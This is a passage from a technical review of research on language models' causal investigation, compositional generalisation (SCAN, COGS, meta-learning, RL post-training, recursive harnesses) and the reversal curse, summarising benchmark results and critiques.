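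GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed in fewer than 4%, although it scored up to 90% on the harder ACED-Query tasks. Performance on well-posed causal questions is therefore a poor guide to how well a model investigates.

The agents failed at different stages. Opus 5.5 tested a control that affected the real cause, without changing others, in only 59% of the 54 cases in one run. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the right direction in almost 90%, but they tried a fix that worked in only about half of their investigations, often because the dose was wrong or a second control was missing. Agents that tried a working fix nearly always recommended it. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems with two independent causes.

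A simple procedure that ranks the controls by their correlation with the output and then tests them found a working fix in 51% of cases, against 53% for the best model, GPT-6 Astra. The comparison somewhat favours the procedure, because it keeps all its data, while the models had only their latest result and their own notes unless they wrote code to reopen the rest. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56%, but GPT-6.1 Sol's did not change. The test also assigns causal roles at random, which removes the background knowledge a real scientist would use to narrow the search, so it may understate how useful these models are in practice.

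### Prompts, training and code

Prompts that spell out a causal procedure have helped most where a plain prompt did badly. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) splits each Corr2Cause problem into the steps of the PC algorithm, the causal discovery method that Nastl and Hardt had tried on tabular data. All five models tested improved over baseline prompts, and they kept the gain when the variables were renamed, unlike fine-tuned models. On CounterBench, one such procedure helped GPT-4o but made no difference to GPT-3.5. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 89.9% with a longer procedure that adds checking and backtracking, compared with 68.0% with a plain prompt.

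A general instruction to think step by step is less reliable. In METER, it raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on counterfactual questions from 62.1% to 67.4%, but lowered GPT-4o's score on intervention questions from 78.0% to 75.1%. A few worked examples raised Gemini 3 Pro's counterfactual score from 73.1% to 77.5%.

In *Better Think Thrice*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried a check called double counterfactual consistency on six small open models. The model answers a question, changes one condition and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers differ, it starts over. The check improved results on school mathematics problems with an added "what if" condition. On problems with irrelevant information added, the worked examples in the prompt made the Qwen models do worse than with a plain prompt, but the check helped them once Lin and colleagues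 removed the examples. On altered programming questions, it helped only the Llama models. A model can also pass the check with a wrong answer by repeating it the third time.

Training on causal questions produces large gains that are hard to interpret. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four open models on 16,000 CLadder examples, and their accuracy rose from between 52% and 64% to above 94%. With 4,000 examples, the same models improved on CounterBench from about 50% to between 59% and 72%. The models may have learned something general about causes, but the random forest did even better using only surface features.

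In ACED-Query, code tools raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the harder tasks from 64% to 77% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 80% to 61%. Each agent had only four turns, and writing programs used some of them. When Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues limited the amount of data instead of the number of turns, the agent with code improved on decision tasks with eight of the nine models they tried.

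## Following new combinations of commands: the SCAN test

SCAN, a toy language of movement commands, has been the most direct test of whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned. The idea behind the test is older than modern neural networks.

### John loves the girl

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. They called this link between abilities systematicity. Someone who learned English by memorising a huge phrase book would lack it, because they could learn any page without the others. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that speakers have it because they build both sentences from the same parts, and that thoughts must have reusable parts too.

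A neural network does not have to work this way. It could, for example, have one unit for John as the lover and another, unconnected unit for John as the loved. The network might then be able to represent one of the two sentences but not the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the design of networks permits such gaps, whereas a system that assembles thoughts from shared parts rules them out. They made a related argument about productivity, the ability to understand ever longer sentences by applying the same rules repeatedly.

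### Translating commands into actions

SCAN turns both arguments into an experiment. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, generated 20,910 commands from 13 words. A network must translate each command into a sequence built from six actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. A longer command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" means that the second half comes first. To "walk around left" is to turn left and walk, four times over, and to "jump opposite left" is to turn left twice and then jump. The translation is therefore

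LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP.

A few rules generate the whole language, such as

translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)

translate(x after y) = translate(y) translate(x).

A learner that has these rules needs only one example of a new verb to use it in every combination.

Lake and Baroni trained 180 configurations of recurrent networks, which were then the standard choice for translation. They split the commands into training and test sets in several ways.

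| Commands kept for testing | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All that require more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All combinations containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| All combinations containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the last two tests, the networks practised the command on its own many times, and saw other verbs in every kind of combination.

The networks could generalise to some new combinations. On random splits, one of them reached about 93% accuracy after training on only 4% of the commands. The difference between "turn left" and "jump" suggests that they relied on seeing an action in varied contexts. In training, LTURN appeared in the translations of many commands that don't contain "turn left", such as "walk left", but JUMP appeared only by itself. The internal representation of "run" was close to those of "look" and "walk", while that of "jump" was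 not close to any other. Adding eight combinations with "jump" to the training data raised accuracy on the others to 38.3%, and adding 32 raised it to 88.4%, whereas a person who had grasped the rule would not need 32 examples.

Strange errors occurred even in the "turn left" test, despite the good score. One network correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". On long commands, the networks rarely succeeded unless the answer was only slightly longer than those in training. Telling the best network how many actions to produce raised its score from 20.8% to 60.2%, so stopping too early was only part of the problem.

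*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves conceded that the "jump" test might be too opaque, since a network has no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking. People already know this. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes a follow-up that avoids the problem by rearranging familiar words, as in "jump around right". Recurrent networks still did not learn the rules. Convolutional networks did better on SCAN, but their errors were not systematic.

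In COGS, a later test, a model must translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meaning. The formula for "A hedgehog ate the cake" must identify the hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten. In Lake and Baroni (2023), *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, a standard transformer got 0.12% of sentences wrong when they resembled the training data and 6.08% wrong when they used words in new ways. New sentence structures were much harder, even for a network trained specifically to recombine words.

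### Supplying the rules or the steps

One remedy is to give the network symbolic machinery, as Xinyun Chen and colleagues did in 2020 with neural-symbolic stack machines. The network learns to issue instructions, and an ordinary program carries them out using a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first. The program can set aside the translation of one phrase while it works on another, then join the two. The system scored 100% on SCAN, including the long commands, and on several other small tasks, such as parsing artificial grammars.

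The designers had supplied recursion and the operations for joining sequences, which are most of what SCAN requires. Ordinary language is less regular. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves give the example of "kicked the bucket", whose meaning does not follow from "kicked" and "bucket". A stack does not help a model choose between the literal and idiomatic readings.

Least-to-most prompting, which Denny Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the prompt rather than the network. A few worked examples show a language model how to split a command into shorter ones. The model then translates these in order, with its earlier answers included in the prompt. For "jump around left twice", it might translate "jump left", then "jump around left", then the whole command. With 14 examples, a version of GPT-3 trained on code scored at least 99% on every SCAN split, compared with 16% when the prompt only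 showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

That is far fewer examples than the thousands used to train specialised systems, but the comparison favours the language model, which had already been trained on English text containing many uses of "jump". The method also depends on finding a good way to split the problem. SCAN commands can be split at fixed words, but questions in natural language often cannot, and later researchers had to add prompts that parsed each question first.

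Pretraining also makes it harder to tell what is new to a model, as it did with CLIP. Xu, Wang and Wang (*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, 2026) point out that a combination missing from the examples in a test may still have appeared in pretraining. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, 2026) likewise consider SCAN and COGS a poor fit for pretrained models.

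### Practising on thousands of invented languages

In 2023 Lake and Baroni tried learning-to-learn, a remedy they had suggested in the SCAN paper. They called their version meta-learning for compositionality. They trained a standard transformer with only 1.4 million parameters on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated rules. In each task, the network saw example instructions with their answers, then had to answer new instructions. After training, the weights stayed fixed, as with TabPFN, so the network had to work out the unfamiliar rules of the final test from the examples alone.

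The researchers gave 25 people the same kind of test, with nonsense words and coloured circles. If "dax" means a red circle and "dax fep" means three red circles, "fep" presumably means "three times". "Kiki" joins the phrases on either side of it in reverse order, so if "lug" means a blue circle, "dax kiki lug" means a blue circle followed by a red one. After 14 examples, people gave the answer that follows from the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. For answers longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5% and 77.8%.

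People's mistakes followed patterns, such as treating every word as the name of one colour. The network made similar mistakes, partly because Lake and Baroni had included such errors in its training answers at about the rate they had observed in people. The network's high accuracy on new rules is therefore stronger evidence of systematic learning than its human-like error rate.

For SCAN, they swapped the meanings of words of the same type from one training task to the next. This trained the network to use a verb it had just seen, which is what the "jump" test requires. Its error rate on that test was 0.22%, compared with 99.27% for the same kind of transformer with ordinary training. On the word-based parts of COGS, the error rate fell from 6.08% to 0.87%. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's long commands and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

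Critics have also found that the network makes unsystematic mistakes within Lake and Baroni's own set-up that people would not make. Lake and Baroni accept that the method does not automatically extend to forms of generalisation that the network has not practised. A new task has to resemble the training tasks, even if its instructions are new. The method thus moves the problem of distribution shift from new sentences to new kinds of task.

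### Which combinations training must cover

*A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) cites early experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which larger fine-tuned language models generally did no better on new combinations than smaller ones, or did worse. Larger models were better at learning from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still outperformed them.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, obtained much better results in a setting where they controlled the training combinations. They created M modules, each a grid of weights Θₖ, and made a task by adding up to K of them together:

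f(x) = Ω · max(0, Σₖ zₖ Θₖ x).

Here zₖ is the strength of module k, Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share, and max(0, ·) replaces negative values with zero. Plain neural networks received the input x and a description of the task, and had to predict f(x). With 16 modules, there are 560 ways to choose three. The networks predicted f(x) for unseen combinations with an R² of 0.95 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. This worked whether the description was a list of numbers, a sentence or a set of examples, though some descriptions required a larger network.

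With enough data, larger networks generalised better, even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation. Memorising every combination takes a network that grows exponentially, but they proved that a network can handle all the combinations with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to M. They did not prove that training will find this solution.

Coverage mattered as much as size. Each module must appear in training, and no group of modules may appear only in isolation from the rest. If modules 1 to 8 combine only with each other, and so do modules 9 to 16, several different sets of modules fit all the training data but give different outputs for mixtures of the two groups, so no learner could identify the right set from that data. SCAN's "jump" test resembles this case, because "jump" never appears with other words in training. Accuracy did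 not suffer when a few modules were very common, but it fell noticeably when a few were rare.

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) found similar results with images. Vision models benefited from a greater variety of combinations, and more data alone was not enough. But outside the laboratory, nobody can list the modules behind a collection of photographs or web pages, so a developer cannot simply check whether the collection covers them.

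Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* that a combination can look new without requiring a model to do anything new. For example, "walk and walk" and "walk twice" have the same translation in SCAN. Pruthi and colleagues call such pairs composition equivalent. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of functions to strings of letters. The functions included sorting the letters, keeping only the vowels and finding the most frequent letter. Some transformers learned to give only the final answer, while others also learned to write out the result of each step.

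The answer-only models scored 4% when no test sequence shared its overall effect with a training sequence, and 70% when every test sequence did. In a second experiment, each function replaced letters according to a random table, so different sequences almost never had the same effect. The answer-only models scored zero on new sequences of every length from two to six, while the step-by-step models were almost perfect.

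This seems to conflict with the success of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks also gave only final answers. The results probably differ because the parts combine differently. Redhardt and colleagues added their modules together, so a network can process them in parallel. In a sequence of functions, each step needs the previous step's result, and a model that writes out those results has to learn only single steps.

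Step-by-step models still need good coverage. Pruthi and colleagues measured how much the position of each function differed between training and testing with

D = (1/k) Σⱼ D_KL(P_test(Tⱼ) ‖ P_train(Tⱼ)),

where k is the length of the sequence and Tⱼ is the function in position j. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL is zero if each function is equally likely to occupy that position in both sets, and large if testing often puts a function where training rarely did. As D rose, accuracy fell steadily for both types of model. A model may therefore know how to sort letters and still fail when sorting comes first, if it nearly always came later in training.

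They found a similar effect in Llama 3 8B, a pretrained language model, when it predicted the output of short programs. Its accuracy rose substantially after fine-tuning on programs that did the same job in a different way, but very little after fine-tuning on programs that did other jobs. Real programs differ in many ways at once, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments. None of these experiments used a model close in strength to the best models of December 2026.

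### Rewarding the whole answer

Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict each word of the correct answer in turn. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested whether rewarding complete answers works better. After some ordinary fine-tuning, their models produced eight answers to each question, and training made the answers with above-average rewards more likely. One version rewarded only perfect answers, while the other gave partial credit for using the right actions and for arranging them in the right pattern.

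The table gives accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | SCAN, longer answers | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 |
| Reward for perfect answers | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 |
| Partial credit | 23.4 | 70.7 | 82.9 |

Gains for a 7B Qwen model were also small, and neither model reached 25% on the longer SCAN answers. With partial credit, Llama matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions in these answers, but each answer has 24 or more actions, so even a low error rate makes at least one mistake likely.

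Fu and Liu then had Llama answer each long command ten times. At least one answer was correct for 23.8% of commands after word-by-word training, and for 23.8% to 24.4% after RL. So RL mainly made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce, and added few new ones. The experiment covers only models that output the actions directly, so it does not settle what RL can do for models that learn to reason at length or use software tools.

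### Failure, or no guarantee

The objection is no longer tenable if it claims that neural networks fail to recombine what they know. An ordinary transformer learned to use "jump" in new commands almost without error once its training had included practice with new words, and Redhardt and colleagues needed no special design. People are not perfectly systematic either. Participants in Lake and Baroni's experiment broke the rules in about a fifth of their answers.

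The claim about guarantees still holds, because a network's success depends on which combinations it trained on and how it produces its answers. A good score on one kind of novelty does not ensure a good score on another. Dhar and colleagues also found that the internal activity of language models with 2 to 14 billion parameters contained information about relations such as a small elephant being an animal but not a small animal. Yet the models' answers were unreliable, and often got worse in larger models or after training to follow instructions.

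Asking a model to state the rules tests more directly whether it has found them. Xu and colleagues showed language models 16 strings of four letters, each paired with a grid of symbols, and asked for a program that produced the grids. Each letter controlled four cells. On a scale where 100 means that the program fully uses this structure, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, 27.3 when it controlled a column and 0.7 when it controlled four random cells. In the random case its programs were nearly always correct but did little more than list all 16 examples, which shows that a model can produce the correct output without finding the rule. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

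Fodor and Pylyshyn also wanted an explanation of why thought is systematic. *Systematicity redux* presents their challenge as a dilemma: a theory based on neural networks must explain systematicity, but if it does so by building a symbolic system inside the network, it offers no alternative to symbols. Redhardt and colleagues decoded a task's modules from the internal activity of networks that generalised well. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could take this as a sign of symbolic parts, but the network may not use them, as with the causal arrows in TabPFN.

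Engineers can test a symbolic translator one rule at a time, because if it applies each SCAN rule correctly, it will translate every command correctly, including those nobody has tried. With a neural network, even thousands of correct translations are good evidence only about commands whose parts appeared in similar positions and alongside similar parts during training. Covering enough combinations in training is harder for long reasoning problems, because the number of possible combinations grows with every step.

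## Combining skills that a language model already has

A language model may be able to do every part of a task and still fail at the whole. Some of these failures need no special explanation. If a model gets each step right with probability p, makes its errors independently and never corrects one, it completes n steps with probability

pⁿ.

If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps only 37% of the time. This is called compounding error. Raising the accuracy per step to 99.9% raises the completion rate to 90%. To show that a model is bad at combining skills, an experiment has to find more failures than the model's accuracy on the separate parts predicts. A model that catches its own mistakes can do better than this calculation predicts.

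### Multiplication and the Tower of Hanoi

Dziri, Lu and colleagues found in *Faith and Fate* (2023) that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and that its accuracy fell to almost zero on longer numbers. Accuracy declined in the same way on logic puzzles and on a problem about choosing numbers from a list. This decline does not by itself show a special weakness in combining skills, because small error rates at each step compound. If a three-digit multiplication takes about 20 elementary steps, 97.4% accuracy per step would give 59% overall.

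Their fine-tuning results are harder to explain in this way. They trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, most of the possible ones up to a certain size. The model was nearly perfect on held-out examples of the same sizes but failed on larger ones. Multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 single-digit products, compared with nine for three-digit numbers, so a model that gets 99% of the smaller problems right should still get about 98% of the larger ones right. Training on written-out steps did not fix this, and neither did a $50,000 run that continued long after accuracy had levelled off.

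Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching fragments of calculations in their training data. The models had also learned shortcuts. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can get that digit right without doing the rest of the calculation.

A similar argument arose over reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of them, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. In one of these, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both fell to zero beyond a certain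 size.

For the Tower of Hanoi, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports the sharp decline at about eight disks, or 255 moves. A model that gets 99% of moves right would finish a puzzle of that length 8% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right would finish it 77% of the time. Compounding errors could therefore explain much of the collapse. They explain less well why the models did not benefit when Shojaee and colleagues supplied the algorithm, or why the models began to think less near the point of collapse while still far below their output limit.

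Critics objected that the test required longer answers than the models could give. The full solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves, or about 98,000 tokens (word pieces) at three per move, but the output limit was 64,000. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and other models did very well on 15 disks when the prompt asked for a program that prints the moves. This was a preliminary test, and the program is a standard textbook exercise, so the result shows that the models knew the method, not that they could work through it move by move. The output limit can't explain failures with ten disks, which require only 1,023 moves.

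Some of the other puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat for all puzzles with more than three pairs, but six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size. A score of zero on those puzzles is therefore no evidence about reasoning. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* adds that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out, while a puzzle with a short solution may require a long search. This would explain why models could make more than 100 correct Hanoi moves but fail at shorter planning problems.

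Current systems can do either task fairly easily by writing and running a program. In *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) cite OpenAI's September 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as an example of what language models can now do. But they consider the models unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

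### Ten questions in one prompt

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, gave models several unrelated questions in one prompt and marked each answer separately. They used only questions that the model had already answered correctly in all three attempts. No answer depended on another, so compounding error would not lower accuracy per question. Yet Claude Opus 5 lost about seven percentage points when it answered ten questions at once from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Selecting questions that the model got right by luck could not have caused the loss, because Li and colleagues measured its accuracy on single questions again in fresh runs. Lack of space was not the cause either, since most answers used less than a quarter of the text the models could handle.

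The models seem to have thought too little about each question. Let T(k) be the number of tokens a model spends thinking about a question when the prompt contains k questions. Across seven open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, Li and colleagues found that

T(k) / T(1) ≈ kᵐ,

with a median m of −0.54. With ten questions in the prompt, each therefore gets about 29% of the thinking it would get alone. Easy and hard questions lost roughly the same share. Questions that normally took little thought could spare it, but those that took a lot often ended up with too little. When Li and colleagues gave a model one question and cut off its thinking at the length it had used in the group, accuracy again fell most on the questions that needed long thinking.

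This problem differs from an inability to combine skills because asking the demanding questions separately or in small groups solves it. A model that could not combine two skills would fail however long it thought. Li and colleagues grouped questions by how much accuracy each had lost in earlier tests. This used about 43% fewer tokens on average than asking every question alone, without reducing accuracy.

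The evidence about Opus 5 is weaker, because Li and colleagues did not measure its thinking per question. In another test, with random groups of six questions from all of GPQA-Diamond, it lost only 0.9 points from an accuracy of 89.5%. These groups were smaller, and they included questions that it sometimes got wrong alone, so its accuracy on those could rise as well as fall. Its output per question fell by 18%, whereas an exponent of −0.54 would mean 62% less thinking. The problem may be shrinking in newer models. For Qwen3.8 27B, the newest open model in the study, the median exponent was −0.15, which means that it does about 71% of its usual thinking on each question when given ten together.

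### Whether reinforcement learning teaches composition

On SCAN, Fu and Liu found that RL mostly made a model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that RL can also teach new skills by combining old ones. Their models could already perform individual string operations, and RL taught them to apply one operation to the result of another. Yuan and colleagues report that this ability carried over to a different task without any RL on combinations in that task, if the model already had that task's basic skills. Training a model to predict the next token on the same data did not have this effect. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* likewise reports that a small transformer learned through RL to solve problems that it had rarely solved before RL, even when given many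 more attempts.

What the model practises matters. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared RL on single operations with RL on sequences of operations. A single operation could insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to give [1, 2, 4, 3]. A sequence could then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, to give [2, 5, 4, 3]. They used five data structures, including lists and search trees. They trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30.

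Training on single operations often made models better at those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. Each sequence contains several operations, so the model trained on sequences was trained on more operations in the same number of steps. This cannot fully explain the difference, because in the hardest test, which required models to merge the results of separate branches, all of them were almost perfect on single operations. The score of the model trained on single operations still fell to nearly zero on the full task as the task grew.

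He and colleagues explain the difference with a bound on the probability of failing a task of T steps,

P(failure) ≤ C · ε,

where ε is the error rate on single operations in training. C measures how well training covers the situations that come up during the longer task, and it is never less than T. Suppose that ε is 0.1% and the task has 30 steps. If training covers these situations in the right proportions, the model fails at most 3% of the time. If one of them is ten times rarer in training than in the task, C is at least 300, and the bound rises to 30% or more. Conversely, a model that usually completes whole sequences must usually get the first operation right, so it must be good at that operation on its own.

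A small test of tool use showed the same pattern. Models trained on requests that needed one function call did not do well on requests that needed several, but models trained on requests that needed several calls could handle those that needed one. Training on sequences brought only modest gains on tasks that required a new skill.

These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, who rewarded their models for combining skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a more direct conflict. In that study, a model that could solve individual algebra problems improved through RL on chains of three to five problems only if it had already been fine-tuned on some chains of two. One possible reason is that RL strengthens successful attempts, and a model that never completes a chain has no successful attempts to strengthen.

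Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, found a way to provide such examples without human answers. The model solves small problems, a fixed rule joins its answers into the answer to a larger problem, and the model then trains on the result. For example, 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 give 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The rule fails when a digit carries over from one block to the next, so Shin and colleagues filtered out those cases. A small transformer that started with numbers of three to seven digits progressed in stages to 23 digits. It also learned to add numbers with carries between blocks, although the filter had removed these cases from its new training data.

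The method depends on accurate answers to the small problems. When finding routes through connected rooms, a model that began with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on mazes of two to 13 rooms, but one that began with 79.9% reached only 19.4%. A short round of the method made later RL more effective even when the method did not fully succeed, especially when the model had rarely succeeded by itself.

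A model that can combine two problems can often combine more. *Composition-RL* (2026) joins ordinary problems so that the answer to one appears in the next. Compared with RL on the separate problems, RL on pairs raised accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion. The shape of the combination matters as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After RL, the models could handle more numbers and expressions with new structures. They learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and stayed weak at expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as a − (b × (c + d)).

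### Skills that work separately but not together

*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) examines skills that developers add to a finished model. Each skill is a set of 20 learned vectors placed before the input, while the model's weights stay fixed. One skill moves the first digit of a number to the end, so 26647378 becomes 66473782. Another swaps neighbouring digits, which turns that result into 66747328.

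When two skills were placed before the same input in a single call, small models applied both correctly at most 7.6% of the time on average. With two calls, where the first call's output became the second's input, accuracy was between 88% and 100%. Compounding error cannot explain the single-call failures, since two skills that each work 90% of the time should both work about 81% of the time.

The failures depended on which vectors the skill had been trained with. Skills trained alongside other learned skills had a median accuracy of 98.0% on one model and 95.3% on another when combined with those same partners. When the researchers replaced the partners with separately learned versions of the same operations, accuracy fell to 12.7% and 0.5%, even though each replacement worked at least 90% of the time alone. So two sets of vectors can perform the same operation and still not be interchangeable.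 This suggests that add-on skills learned separately may not combine reliably in a library, but it is weak evidence about skills that a model learns together in its ordinary weights.

### Recursive language models

Two calls succeeded where one failed because each call received a familiar kind of input. Zhang and colleagues apply this idea to very long texts with a recursive language model, a harness that lets a model write code that can call other models. The harness keeps the text in a Python session, outside the model's prompt. The main model prints a few samples of the text and writes a program to split it. The program can send each piece to a fresh model call with a short question, then count, sort or compare the answers. Nobody has to show the model how to split each kind of problem, as they do in least-to-most prompting.

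For example, the program could count how many of several thousand questions ask about a place by sending them to the model in batches for labelling and adding up the labels. A longer list requires more batches, but each call still resembles those the model can handle. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution", even though the task as a whole is unlike anything in training.

They used RL to train a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters in three setups on short versions of six tasks, then tested each setup on longer versions. The first setup read the whole text in its prompt, the second could search the text with code but not call other models, and the third was the full recursive system. The table shows average scores on the long tasks, where 1 is perfect and lengths are in thousands of tokens.

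| Task | Training length | Test length | Text in prompt | Code only | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 | 32–64 | 2,000–4,000 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| GraphWalks | up to 128 | 256–1,000 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| OOLONG | 32 | 256 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8 | 32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval | 8 | 128 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| LongBench-Pro | 32 | 256 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.40 |

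Before training, the recursive system scored 0.02 on MRCRv2, which requires finding particular passages in a long text, and 0.32 on OOLONG, which requires labelling and counting many short items, so the harness alone did not produce these gains. Code alone accounts for much of the improvement on MRCRv2 and on GraphWalks, which involves following links in a network, because a short program can handle most of either task however long the input is. Calls to other models matter more on OOLONG because a program cannot judge what each item means.

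The comparison on MRCRv2 is the least fair, because its texts are many times longer than the model was built to read. The version with the text in its prompt was therefore almost certain to score near zero. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance, since Ada-LEval had only 50 test questions and a difference of 0.10 amounts to five questions.

The trained system also did better in domains missing from its training. On a version of OOLONG about spam messages, it scored 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the version with the text in its prompt. The scores were 0.30 and 0.23 for finding similar mathematics problems, and 0.19 and 0.08 for finding particular errors in chatbot transcripts. In separate experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained on one domain, such as matching writing styles, and tested on another that could be split up in the same way, such as matching mathematics problems. The recursive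 system again transferred best.

Transfer was much weaker when the new tasks had to be split up differently. On eight harder tests, RL on the short tasks raised the 30-billion-parameter model's average from 15.3 to 22.3 out of 100, no better than the 22.6 it scored without RL when the text was in its prompt. A stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved only from 46.1 to 48.5. Fine-tuning on artificial tasks raised that model's average to 58.5, but Claude Opus 5.5 had designed those tasks after studying separate examples from each family of tests. The method is therefore useful to a developer who knows what kind of work is coming, but the result is weaker evidence of how the system would cope with an unfamiliar kind.

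Zhang and colleagues then gave this fine-tuned model sequences of four tasks, where solving each task unlocked the next. The model solved the chosen tasks 97.5% of the time when given them separately, and multiplying the success rates gives about 90% for all four. Its actual success rate was 55.2%, even with two attempts at each task. The 90% is probably somewhat too high because the tasks were ones on which the model had done well, but this is hardly enough to explain the gap. By default, the model worked through all four tasks in one growing record of its own actions. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the system lowered the success rate to 47.2%, while further training on how to do so raised it to 77.5%.

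## Facts that a model has learned but cannot reuse: the reversal curse

Language models can also fail to reuse an individual fact they have learned. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that mentions B and asks for A. A person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also answer "Who was the first woman in space?"

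Berglund and colleagues invented famous people, so that no model could already know them, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about them. For 30 people, the name always came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". For another 30, the description came first. Each statement appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order. Statements about a further 30 people appeared in both orders, to show the model that such statements can be reversed. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model.

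| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When models were trained on statements that put a name before its description, a question containing the description made the correct name no more probable than a random one. Larger models, different training settings and a dataset more than ten times as big did not help. Yet models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference.

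A second experiment used real people. Across 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 could name a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When Berglund and colleagues asked for the child in each pair, GPT-4 gave the right name at least once in ten tries for only 33% of them. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. But Llama-1 models without any such training had the same difficulty.

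A model's failure to infer "B is A" from "A is B" is a fault only if the second statement follows from the first. For example, a model that has learned that every cow is a mammal should not infer that every mammal is a cow. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the curse in terms of a relation and its proper inverse, such as "parent of" and "child of".

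### Why next-word training works in one direction

A standard language model learns by predicting each word from the words before it. For a text x₁, …, xₙ, training minimises

−Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

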